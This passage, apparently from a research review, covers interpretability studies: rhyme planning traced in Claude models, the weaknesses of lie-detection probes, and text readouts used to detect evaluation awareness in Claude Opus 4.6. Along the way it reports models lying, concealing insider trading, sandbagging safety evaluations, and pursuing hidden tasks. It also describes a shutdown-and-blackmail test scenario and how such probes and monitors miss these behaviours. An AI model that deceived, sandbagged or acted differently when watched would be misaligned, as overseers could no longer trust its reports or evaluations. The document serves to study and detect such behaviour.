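Half of Haiku's account is roughly right, because one path combines the 6 and the 9. Nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1 or the sum 3 + 5 + 1, and the tens digit there comes from estimates of size. Some carrying could still happen in the error nodes, but the interventions make it unlikely that the answer depends mainly on it.

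Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do sums by a separate process. This is plausible, but they traced only how Haiku produced "95", not how it produced the explanation. The experiment is evidence that Haiku's explanation is inaccurate, but not that Haiku was lying. Haiku also gave the explanation after answering, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning a model writes before answering would be equally wrong.

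### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. Anthropic's public summary also says that the method shows part of what happens inside the model.

A second figure, 50%, is easy to misquote. It is how often the uncorrected replacement for an 18-layer research model, not Haiku, chose the same next token as the original. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. For Haiku, the comparable sign that the replacement is imperfect is the transcoder's reconstruction error, which was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

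The copy can also match an activation without computing it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected copy and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. In their case studies, they usually tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether an effect exists, but it makes the effect look more robust than testing a single layer chosen in advance would.

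Because the method freezes the attention patterns, it doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph shows that it drew on the tokens around option B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. For the same reason, the method explains little about the indirect-object task, which depends on shifting attention from one name to another.

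Each graph also describes only one token of one prompt, and the team had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. Graphs are also difficult to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Learned features vary so much with dictionary size that this may reflect the transcoder more than Haiku, but it still makes it hard to show that two prompts use the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the examples they studied. They think planning in poems is probably more widespread but do not claim that it is.

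### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the carrot couplet with a much larger Claude model, Opus 4.6, and a different method. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text and rebuilds the activation from the text. At the newline, the text it produced repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the rhyme.

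To test whether this affected the output, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between them, at the newline only. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have more effect at another layer, may extend over several tokens, or may be imperfectly preserved in the conversion to text.

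This extends the result to a second model and method, with the same poem. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. If it did, "rabbit" at the newline could be partly a memory of the published line, though the edit would still show that what is stored at the newline affects the ending. The same result on a new couplet would be better evidence that Opus 4.6 had worked out the ending.

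### Open models

Several groups have looked for rhyme planning in models whose weights anyone can download. If one of these models can't rhyme, the absence of a plan in it would tell us little about Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen was also the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*), gave 985 opening lines on 43 topics to Qwen-3 models of several sizes. The larger models completed more than half with a true rhyme, and the smaller ones failed more often.

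What a model stores at the newline also seems to depend on its size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used 1,200 couplets to train and test probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The probes predicted the second line's rhyme much better from the last word of the first line and from the newline than from later positions. The signal at the newline appeared as models got larger.

This evidence is correlational, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, and it supports a weaker claim than that the model has planned a word. Because the first line already determines the rhyme, a probe at the newline may be detecting the sound of "grab it" even if no feature for "rabbit" is present there. The paper's term, "planning-compatible representations", is suitably cautious.

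Size does not fully explain the difference, because *What's the plan?* (2026) compared two models of about the same size, Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and steering at the newline could change the rhyme only in Gemma. Gemma also has a feature for words that rhyme with "night". On 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was systematically active at the newline after the first line, where a rhyme is still to come, and inactive at the newline after the second. The corresponding feature in Llama was no more active at the newline than on words with a different rhyme. Llama might keep the information somewhere else, or find its rhymes later in the line. Either way, a claim that language models store the next rhyme at the newline is false for at least one capable model.

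These studies also use different methods, which makes a negative result hard to interpret. Anthropic started from a finished line and traced "rabbit" backwards. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) had no such tool for the open transcoders it used, so it searched for features that directly promote a rhyming word. As the paper points out, this search can detect a plan only if the plan shows up in those features. It would miss a plan that influences the line without directly promoting the final word.

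### What "Claude plans ahead" can mean

The interventions on the carrot couplet show that a model trained to predict the next token can choose a rhyme in advance. They do not show that even Haiku does this in every poem, and the evidence for Opus 4.6 comes from one couplet.

The word "plan" can also suggest more commitment than there is. *Planning or Improvisation?* describes planning as committing to a candidate ending and composing towards it. Haiku does compose towards candidate endings, but it ends the line in "rabbit" only 22% of the time, so it has hardly committed to that word. More accurately, it prepares several candidates, which then influence the line.

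Lindsey and colleagues argue that this is more than a model predicting its own output, because Haiku represents alternatives and shifting the balance between them changes what it writes. A sceptic could reply that training rewards a network for storing likely later words early whenever they help to predict the words in between, and that these stored words would have the same effects. The experiments don't distinguish between the two descriptions. Within a single line they may hardly differ, since in both a stored word shapes the text before it.

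The choice of description matters more if someone takes the rhyme as evidence that Claude plans a long program or pursues a goal over many steps. A line of verse is short, its last word is tightly constrained, and rhyme may be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which reports rhyme planning in small transformers, searched their features for another subject to test the same way. It did not find the distinct feature clusters the test needs in either code or cooking. The paper suggests that rhymes have such clusters because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web, and it notes that the models might plan code or recipes in a way this method can't detect.

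## Lie-detection probes outside their training data

An attribution graph describes a model's behaviour on a single prompt, whereas researchers who build deception probes want to detect lies in any conversation. They usually train the probe on a few hundred short factual sentences. Running it takes little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. The main uncertainty is whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects other kinds.

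### From false statements to dishonest instructions

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers got negated versions of their training statements wrong, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). For example, a classifier that marked both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true would have learned something that usually accompanied truth in the training sentences, rather than truth itself.

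A false statement is also different from a lie, because a model can be mistaken or reading a sentence someone else wrote. Most later studies count a reply as a lie only if the model asserts something it believes to be false, although a model's beliefs are hard to establish.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe using instructions to be honest or deceptive. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. In both versions, they inserted the start of a factual sentence, such as "The blue whale is the", as if the model had written it, and stopped before the sentence became true or false. They then recorded the activations at one layer and trained a logistic regression to tell which instruction the model had received.

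The words of the reply are the same in both versions, so the probe has to rely on traces that the instruction leaves in the activations. To score a new reply of $T$ tokens, the researchers average over the tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training sets $w$ and $b$. A higher score means that the activations look more like those that followed the dishonest instruction.

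### AUROC and the share of alarms that are right

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that mostly ranks honest replies above lies scores below 0.5.

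AUROC depends only on the ranking, but an alarm also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the probe in this example would catch none of the three lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose their threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary chat requests would set off the alarm.

The probe was trained on sentences about whales and tested on quite different lies in Llama 3.3 70B. The model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, or lied in role-play scenarios. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets like the first two, which is impressive given how much the lies differed from the training sentences.

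The reported detection rate of at least 96% with 1% false alarms is less well supported. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies, instead of from each reply's average score. After they corrected this, the probe detected 73.2% of the lies in the role-play dataset, down from 96%.

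Even the higher rate would produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 97% of deceptive replies, 1% of honest replies set it off, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Of 100,000 replies, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 97 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, or 999. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{97}{97 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

With a detection rate of 73%, the share of alarms that are correct would be about 7%, but the probe would miss 27 lies instead of 3. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 would help more, raising the share to about 49%. A probe whose alarms are correct 9% of the time could still be useful, since a reviewer would read 1,096 replies instead of 100,000 and find almost all the lies. But this calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 1% whatever people use the model for. Natarajan and colleagues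 found that the standard probe flagged many harmless passages of fiction, and they cite an earlier study by Parrack and colleagues that found the same for role-play. On a platform for writing stories, the false-alarm rate could be far higher.

### Other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets, using the smaller model Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to misstate a fact it has learned. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie, which would help explain a score below 0.5.

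Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The information needed to detect lies was therefore present, and the failures come from the change of domain.

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to measure such failures. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote themselves, in seven datasets. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compare the benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which reads layer 20, with one that they trained in the same way at layer 40:

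| What the model does when it lies | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in a game that encourages it | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| States a falsehood on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Conceals insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

A probe built with the same method detects concealed insider trading well at one layer, but at another it scores those lies as less deceptive than honest responses. For denials of knowledge, the two layers swap roles. Someone with only the first two datasets would have had no reason to prefer either layer and could not have predicted which of the other lies the probe would miss.

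Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check Llama's replies in the fourth dataset, and its labels differed from the benchmark's for 34% of the supposed lies. But random labelling errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a score below 0.5.

A probe can have a high AUROC in a new domain and still miss every lie there at its usual threshold. At layer 40, the probe ranked 139 lies in which the model denied knowledge above most honest answers to the same kind of question. It flagged none of them, because they all scored below the threshold set on ordinary chat. When Al Zami and colleagues instead set a threshold from each dataset's own honest answers, allowing 1% false alarms, the probe caught 32% of the lies.

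### Larger models and better-verified lies

Cooney and colleagues found that four kinds of lie detector all tended to work better on more capable models when the models were instructed to lie, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. They tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, using trivia questions that each model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie.

Cooney and colleagues also examined models trained to lie, which are often used to test lie detectors. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. They found little evidence that most earlier models of this kind held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a detector's success or failure on those models is hard to interpret.

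The researchers trained 13 new models from two Qwen models with 27 billion weights. One treats the user as female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning states the belief, and it uses feminine endings when it translates a sentence into French. The researchers kept only replies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, and checked that some of the beliefs also affected unfamiliar tasks.

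On these models, the standard probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance and down from 0.85 on instructed lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a score of 0.52 would mean catching about one lie in twenty. The probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of the lost accuracy came from a badly placed threshold.

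Cooney and colleagues tested whether the standard probe failed because training had changed how the models represent lying. They gave an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to hide the user's gender, and the probe was at chance there too, so it fails on this kind of lie even without special training. They had also developed a second probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?". It worked well on the instructed model (0.85) but dropped to a median of 0.65 on the trained models, so training does seem to be the problem for that probe. The two probes' failures on the trained models look similar but have different causes, the limit of domain for the standard probe and the limit of model for the second.

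A language model given the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected replies in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

### A shared prompt template

Good results in a new domain can also mislead. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested them on lies about the other two, using 12 facts per subject and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. All six AUROCs were 1.000, which seems to show that the model represents lying the same way whatever the topic.

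But every lie in the experiment came from a prompt that opened with an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the invitation would also have scored 1.000 in all six tests, because the topic changed between training and testing but the template stayed the same. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned the template.

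He then tried a second template, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one template and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. These lower figures are better evidence than the perfect ones, but both templates tell the model to say something false, so a probe could detect that instruction whether or not the model carried it out.

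Lying prompts were also longer than honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, a probe trained on English lies still scored 1.000 on four other languages. Probes also still transferred between Qwen and another small model, SmolLM2, but one result for a third, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to near 0. He suspects that the padding disturbed Phi-3, so it is unclear whether the original result depended on prompt length.

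A stricter design uses identical wording for lies and honest replies. Liars' Bench makes this possible for denials of knowledge, since "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows and honest if it doesn't. On Llama's full dataset of such questions, Al Zami and colleagues could reach an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, just by checking whether the reply denied knowledge. Most honest replies claimed knowledge, so a denial was strong evidence of a lie.

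They then kept only replies that consisted of exactly that sentence, 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The layer-40 probe's score fell from 0.936 to 0.779. On the same replies, the range covering 95% of random directions in the activations extended up to 0.733, so the probe scored only slightly above the range expected by chance.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction without using any lies. They compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, adding the same scripted denial to both. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies and 0.840 on those of a Mistral model. Its score was barely above the random range on Qwen and within it on Gemma. The lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so the direction may be detecting a difference between the questions.

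### More varied training data

The evidence so far suggests that probes trained on narrow data generalize poorly. To broaden the data, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including ordinary chats, deception games and agents that misreport what their tools returned. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge is enough to tell whether the last reply is false, without guessing what the model believes.

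Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The dataset pairs both honest and dishonest first answers with both "Yes" and "No", so neither the earlier lie nor the word "Yes" gives away the label. At test time, the researchers often insert each answer in turn and take the difference between the scores:

$$\text{contrast} = s(\text{"No"}) - s(\text{"Yes"})$$

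when "No" would be the lie. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, as a fictional setting might, cancels out. They also tried more flexible probes, including a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

The main test was on agents that use software tools. Each agent was given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to carry out a hidden one. A probe that only detected the secret instruction would do badly, because steps taken before the agent started on the hidden task count as honest. On one set of such tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that served the hidden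 task than a Kimi K3 monitor did. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

This is strong evidence that a probe can work on tasks absent from its training data, but slightly weaker evidence about how it would perform in deployment. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% threshold using honest steps from the test data, whereas a company would have to choose a threshold in advance. The follow-up question also had a format similar to the probe's training data, even though the tasks were new. The researchers warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

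They also returned to seven of the model types that Cooney's group had trained, and added one of their own. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. In another test, two models denied having the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the AUROC was 0.995. The wording therefore can't explain the result, but the models have different weights, and the probe could be detecting that difference instead of the lie. The tests within a single model avoid this problem, but their true and false denials answer different questions, so it would be hard to explain both results by the same confound.

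A simpler method did about as well as the transformer probe on hidden goals. The method is to ask the model whether it told the truth and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. So there is good evidence that these models' lies can be detected, but little evidence that detecting them requires a probe.

The probe failed on a model that deliberately does badly at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model often doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may be right, and a separate method for reading activations supports their explanation. Without such independent support, researchers could excuse any failure by saying that the model lacked the belief. Their own model behaves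 differently for business customers and free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials in the business setting but only 2% in the free one, so an auditor who used the probe only as a free user would have missed nearly all of them.

### Is deception one thing inside a model?

Natarajan and colleagues think that lies are produced by more than one mechanism, so a probe that detects one kind well may miss others. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, layers and facts, and the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Across the ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

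Choosing the best probes after seeing the results inflates their apparent performance, so the researchers also wrote new test sets for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and evasion. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe designed for that type was among the best three. Many of the probes also fell into four groups, with those in each group giving similar scores to the same replies. This suggests that the probes detect more than one signal, but far fewer than 16.

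In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted the directions that separate deceptive from honest arguments by repeatedly finding one, removing it and searching again. They found about 20 in one small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. A network can spread one distinction over many directions, so these may not represent different kinds of deception.

The success of *Telling FIBS* doesn't settle whether different kinds of lie share a signal either, because a flexible probe can learn many separate signals and flag a lie if any of them appears. A more informative experiment would be to train a simple probe on every kind of lie except one and then test it on that one, with matched wording. Al Zami and colleagues did part of this on Llama, without matching the wording. Linear probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, and probes trained on five datasets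 averaged 0.850 on the sixth. The kinds of lie therefore share something that a linear probe can learn, but it could be a speaking style or the presence of an instruction.

Intervening on a direction could help tell these apart. If a direction found in one kind of lie is part of a common mechanism, removing it should also reduce other kinds, and adding it should make an honest model state plausible falsehoods. Nyoma added his direction on eight facts and never got a coherent lie. A looser test had counted all eight as successes, but the model's answers were vague or nonsensical. Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama in scenarios where it had a reason to hide a fact. Their standard probe's direction had no clear effect on how often the model revealed the fact. Another direction, calculated from the model playing deceptive and honest characters, reduced its disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20.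 But the answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner, so this direction may control a style of speech that happens to be evasive.

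## Text readouts of Claude Opus 4.6 and evaluation awareness

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a readout for each activation, consisting of a few short passages of English, whereas a deception probe gives only a score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the NLA in May 2026 and tried it on the carrot couplet.

The researchers used readouts of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than in ordinary use, and its developers would draw the wrong conclusion from the test. In several tests where Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about being tested, the researchers found mentions of a test in the readouts.

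### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy. Researchers take an activation $h$ from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, rescale it, and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt where the numbers for one token would normally go. The prompt asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes a text $z$ of four or five snippets. The reconstructor is a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

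$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which texts that lead to a smaller error become more likely.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

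where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Neither formula includes a term for whether the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't even require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up.

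To prevent this, they trained both parts on example summaries before reinforcement learning. They cut off texts at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

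Opus 4.5 guessed what a model might be thinking from the text alone, without seeing any activations. Its prompt, in the researchers' words, "deliberately leads the witness". If a readout describes the model as expecting or suspecting something, that wording may come from the warm start, even when the content comes from the activation.

The reconstruction score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the readouts, shuffled the snippets or translated them into French. The two parts therefore seem to pass information through the ordinary meaning of the text, not through a private code. However, an activation can still be easy to rebuild from a partly false text, since the true parts may be enough.

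### Fifty readouts per transcript

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 does not blackmail him, and it never writes in its reasoning that this might be a test. But one of the readouts includes the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

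A single readout could be a fluke, so the researchers measured how often readouts referred to being tested. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses, excluding tool calls, and produced a readout for each. A language model then judged whether each readout referred to a test or benchmark. If at least one did, the transcript counted as showing evaluation awareness. A separate grader checked whether the text Opus 4.6 had written expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

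They applied this to seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. On 10 of the 16, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 the written text never mentioned a test. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the share for two of the tests, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems) and 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding.

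The controls were transcripts from real use. Fewer than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations counted as showing evaluation awareness, as did 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, a programming tool. The rate was also low for real conversations flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round Claude's safeguards, which are a useful control because they resemble alignment tests in subject matter.

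The any-of-50 rule makes these percentages hard to interpret. If each readout independently has probability $p$ of mentioning a test, the chance that a transcript counts as aware is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

A false-positive rate of 0.5% per readout would flag 22% of transcripts, and a rate of 0.08% would flag 4%. The same formula, worked backwards, shows how few readouts are needed to produce the published figures:

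| Transcripts | Share counted as aware | Share of readouts needed, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 0.60% |
| Destructive coding test | 16% | 0.35% |
| Claude Code (control) | 4% | 0.08% |
| Ordinary Claude.ai use (control) | under 1% | under 0.02% |

On this assumption, SWE-bench Verified would reach 26% with fewer than one readout in 150 mentioning a test. The true share is probably higher, because nearby tokens have similar activations and mentions are likely to cluster in the same transcripts. "Aware on 26% of problems" doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 had testing in mind throughout a quarter of the problems, or that it gave a 26% probability to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the numbers only to compare conditions.

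A single grading error can make a whole transcript count as aware, so the grader's accuracy matters a great deal. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 readouts they had graded by hand. If the other 3% were all false alarms and that rate held everywhere, 78% of all transcripts would count as aware. Few transcripts from real use do, so false alarms must be much rarer than 3% in ordinary conversations. They could be more common on benchmarks, where many readouts describe exam questions. The researchers say the hardest part of designing the grader was separating references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. For example, a readout about "a complex GPQA-style question" counted as aware, but one about an Indian chemistry exam did not.

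The Claude Code control is also small. It had 2 flagged transcripts out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14% for the true rate. The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor, which is reasonable for a result like 26% but leaves a result of 6% or 7% in doubt. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can pick up evaluation as a topic when nobody is testing the model.

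The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the readouts showed this suspicion. This is partly because the readouts cover only a sample of tokens. If a response has 3,000 tokens and the suspicion takes up 20 of them, 50 random tokens will include at least one of the 20 only about 28% of the time. But readouts from tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either, and the researchers don't have an explanation for this.

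### Three manipulations

Researchers can test a lie probe on statements they know to be false, but they have no such check for readouts of evaluation awareness because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, "the model's true belief is unobservable". They therefore changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was being evaluated, and checked whether the readouts changed too.

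The comparison between tests and real use was one of these manipulations, and steering was another. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt saying the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not say this, and added this vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector increased the share of transcripts counted as showing evaluation awareness, and subtracting it reduced that share. In an earlier set of nine alignment tests, six showed almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, stronger subtraction steadily reduced mentions of being tested in both the readouts and the written text.

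Steering shows that the verbalizer responds to a vector associated with testing. It is weaker evidence about what Opus 4.6 represents without steering. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so some of the effect may just be the verbalizer describing the added vector.

In the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real requests. For instance, a chemistry question from GPQA became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. On all eleven, the share that counted as aware was the same or lower after the rewrite, though several of the differences were within the noise. Unlike steering, this method changes only what the model reads, without editing the activations directly.

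### Invented details

Readouts contain many false statements. Editing the readout on the carrot couplet could change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but one readout on that couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced readouts of Opus 4.6 on ordinary text of the kind used to train language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each readout into separate claims and checked them against the text. Claims about themes, such as the subject being the records of a Korean dynasty, were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person or other entity and 24% for specific details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For example, a readout of the Korean text named a real historical source that the passage never mentions.

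The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the reconstruction score rose. Claims that recurred in the readouts of several neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim from a readout also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. The researchers therefore read for recurring themes and give little weight to a single specific statement. Under the any-of-50 rule, however, one mention in one readout is enough.

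These accuracy figures are all for claims about the text, which Haiku could check by reading it. "The model suspects a test" is a claim about the model, and we have nothing comparable to check it against. Readouts might be more or less accurate about the model's processing than about the text. The figures also come from ordinary prose, whereas the awareness measurements come from a chat model's responses. The figures are a reason to be cautious about the awareness results, but we can't convert them into an error rate for those results.

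Some claims about the model's processing do have independent support. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. References to Russian appeared in the readouts well before the reply began, and in one case before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

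In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the calculator had returned it. The readouts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. Because these case studies were selected, they show that claims based on the readouts can be right, but they don't show how often.

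The researchers also tested a readout by intervening on the model. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model mostly gave even numbers and didn't mention the reward, although the readouts mentioned it. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a readout and steered the model by the same method as in the rhyme edit. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

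This is better evidence than the rhyme result, because the edit never mentions odd numbers, whereas putting "mouse" into the readout might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers say it doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

### High scores from false descriptions

If the training objective does not reward truth, an NLA that starts with false descriptions might keep producing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Zhang and Turner tested this. They trained two NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. Claude wrote its usual summaries for one and deliberately false statements for the other.

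| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means that a language model judged the claim to be true of the text. The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but the first made about ten times as many plausible claims as the second. Reinforcement learning cut the first NLA's plausibility by almost two-thirds and raised the second's slightly.

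One possible explanation is that a few true details are enough. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word has a large effect on the activation. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the final token still reached 0.67.

In the same experiments, Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. A remark that appears regardless of the input takes up space without helping the reconstruction. It is therefore unlikely that the readouts of Opus 4.6 mention tests just because the warm start taught the verbalizer to mention them everywhere. The low rate of such mentions in ordinary conversations also counts against this explanation.

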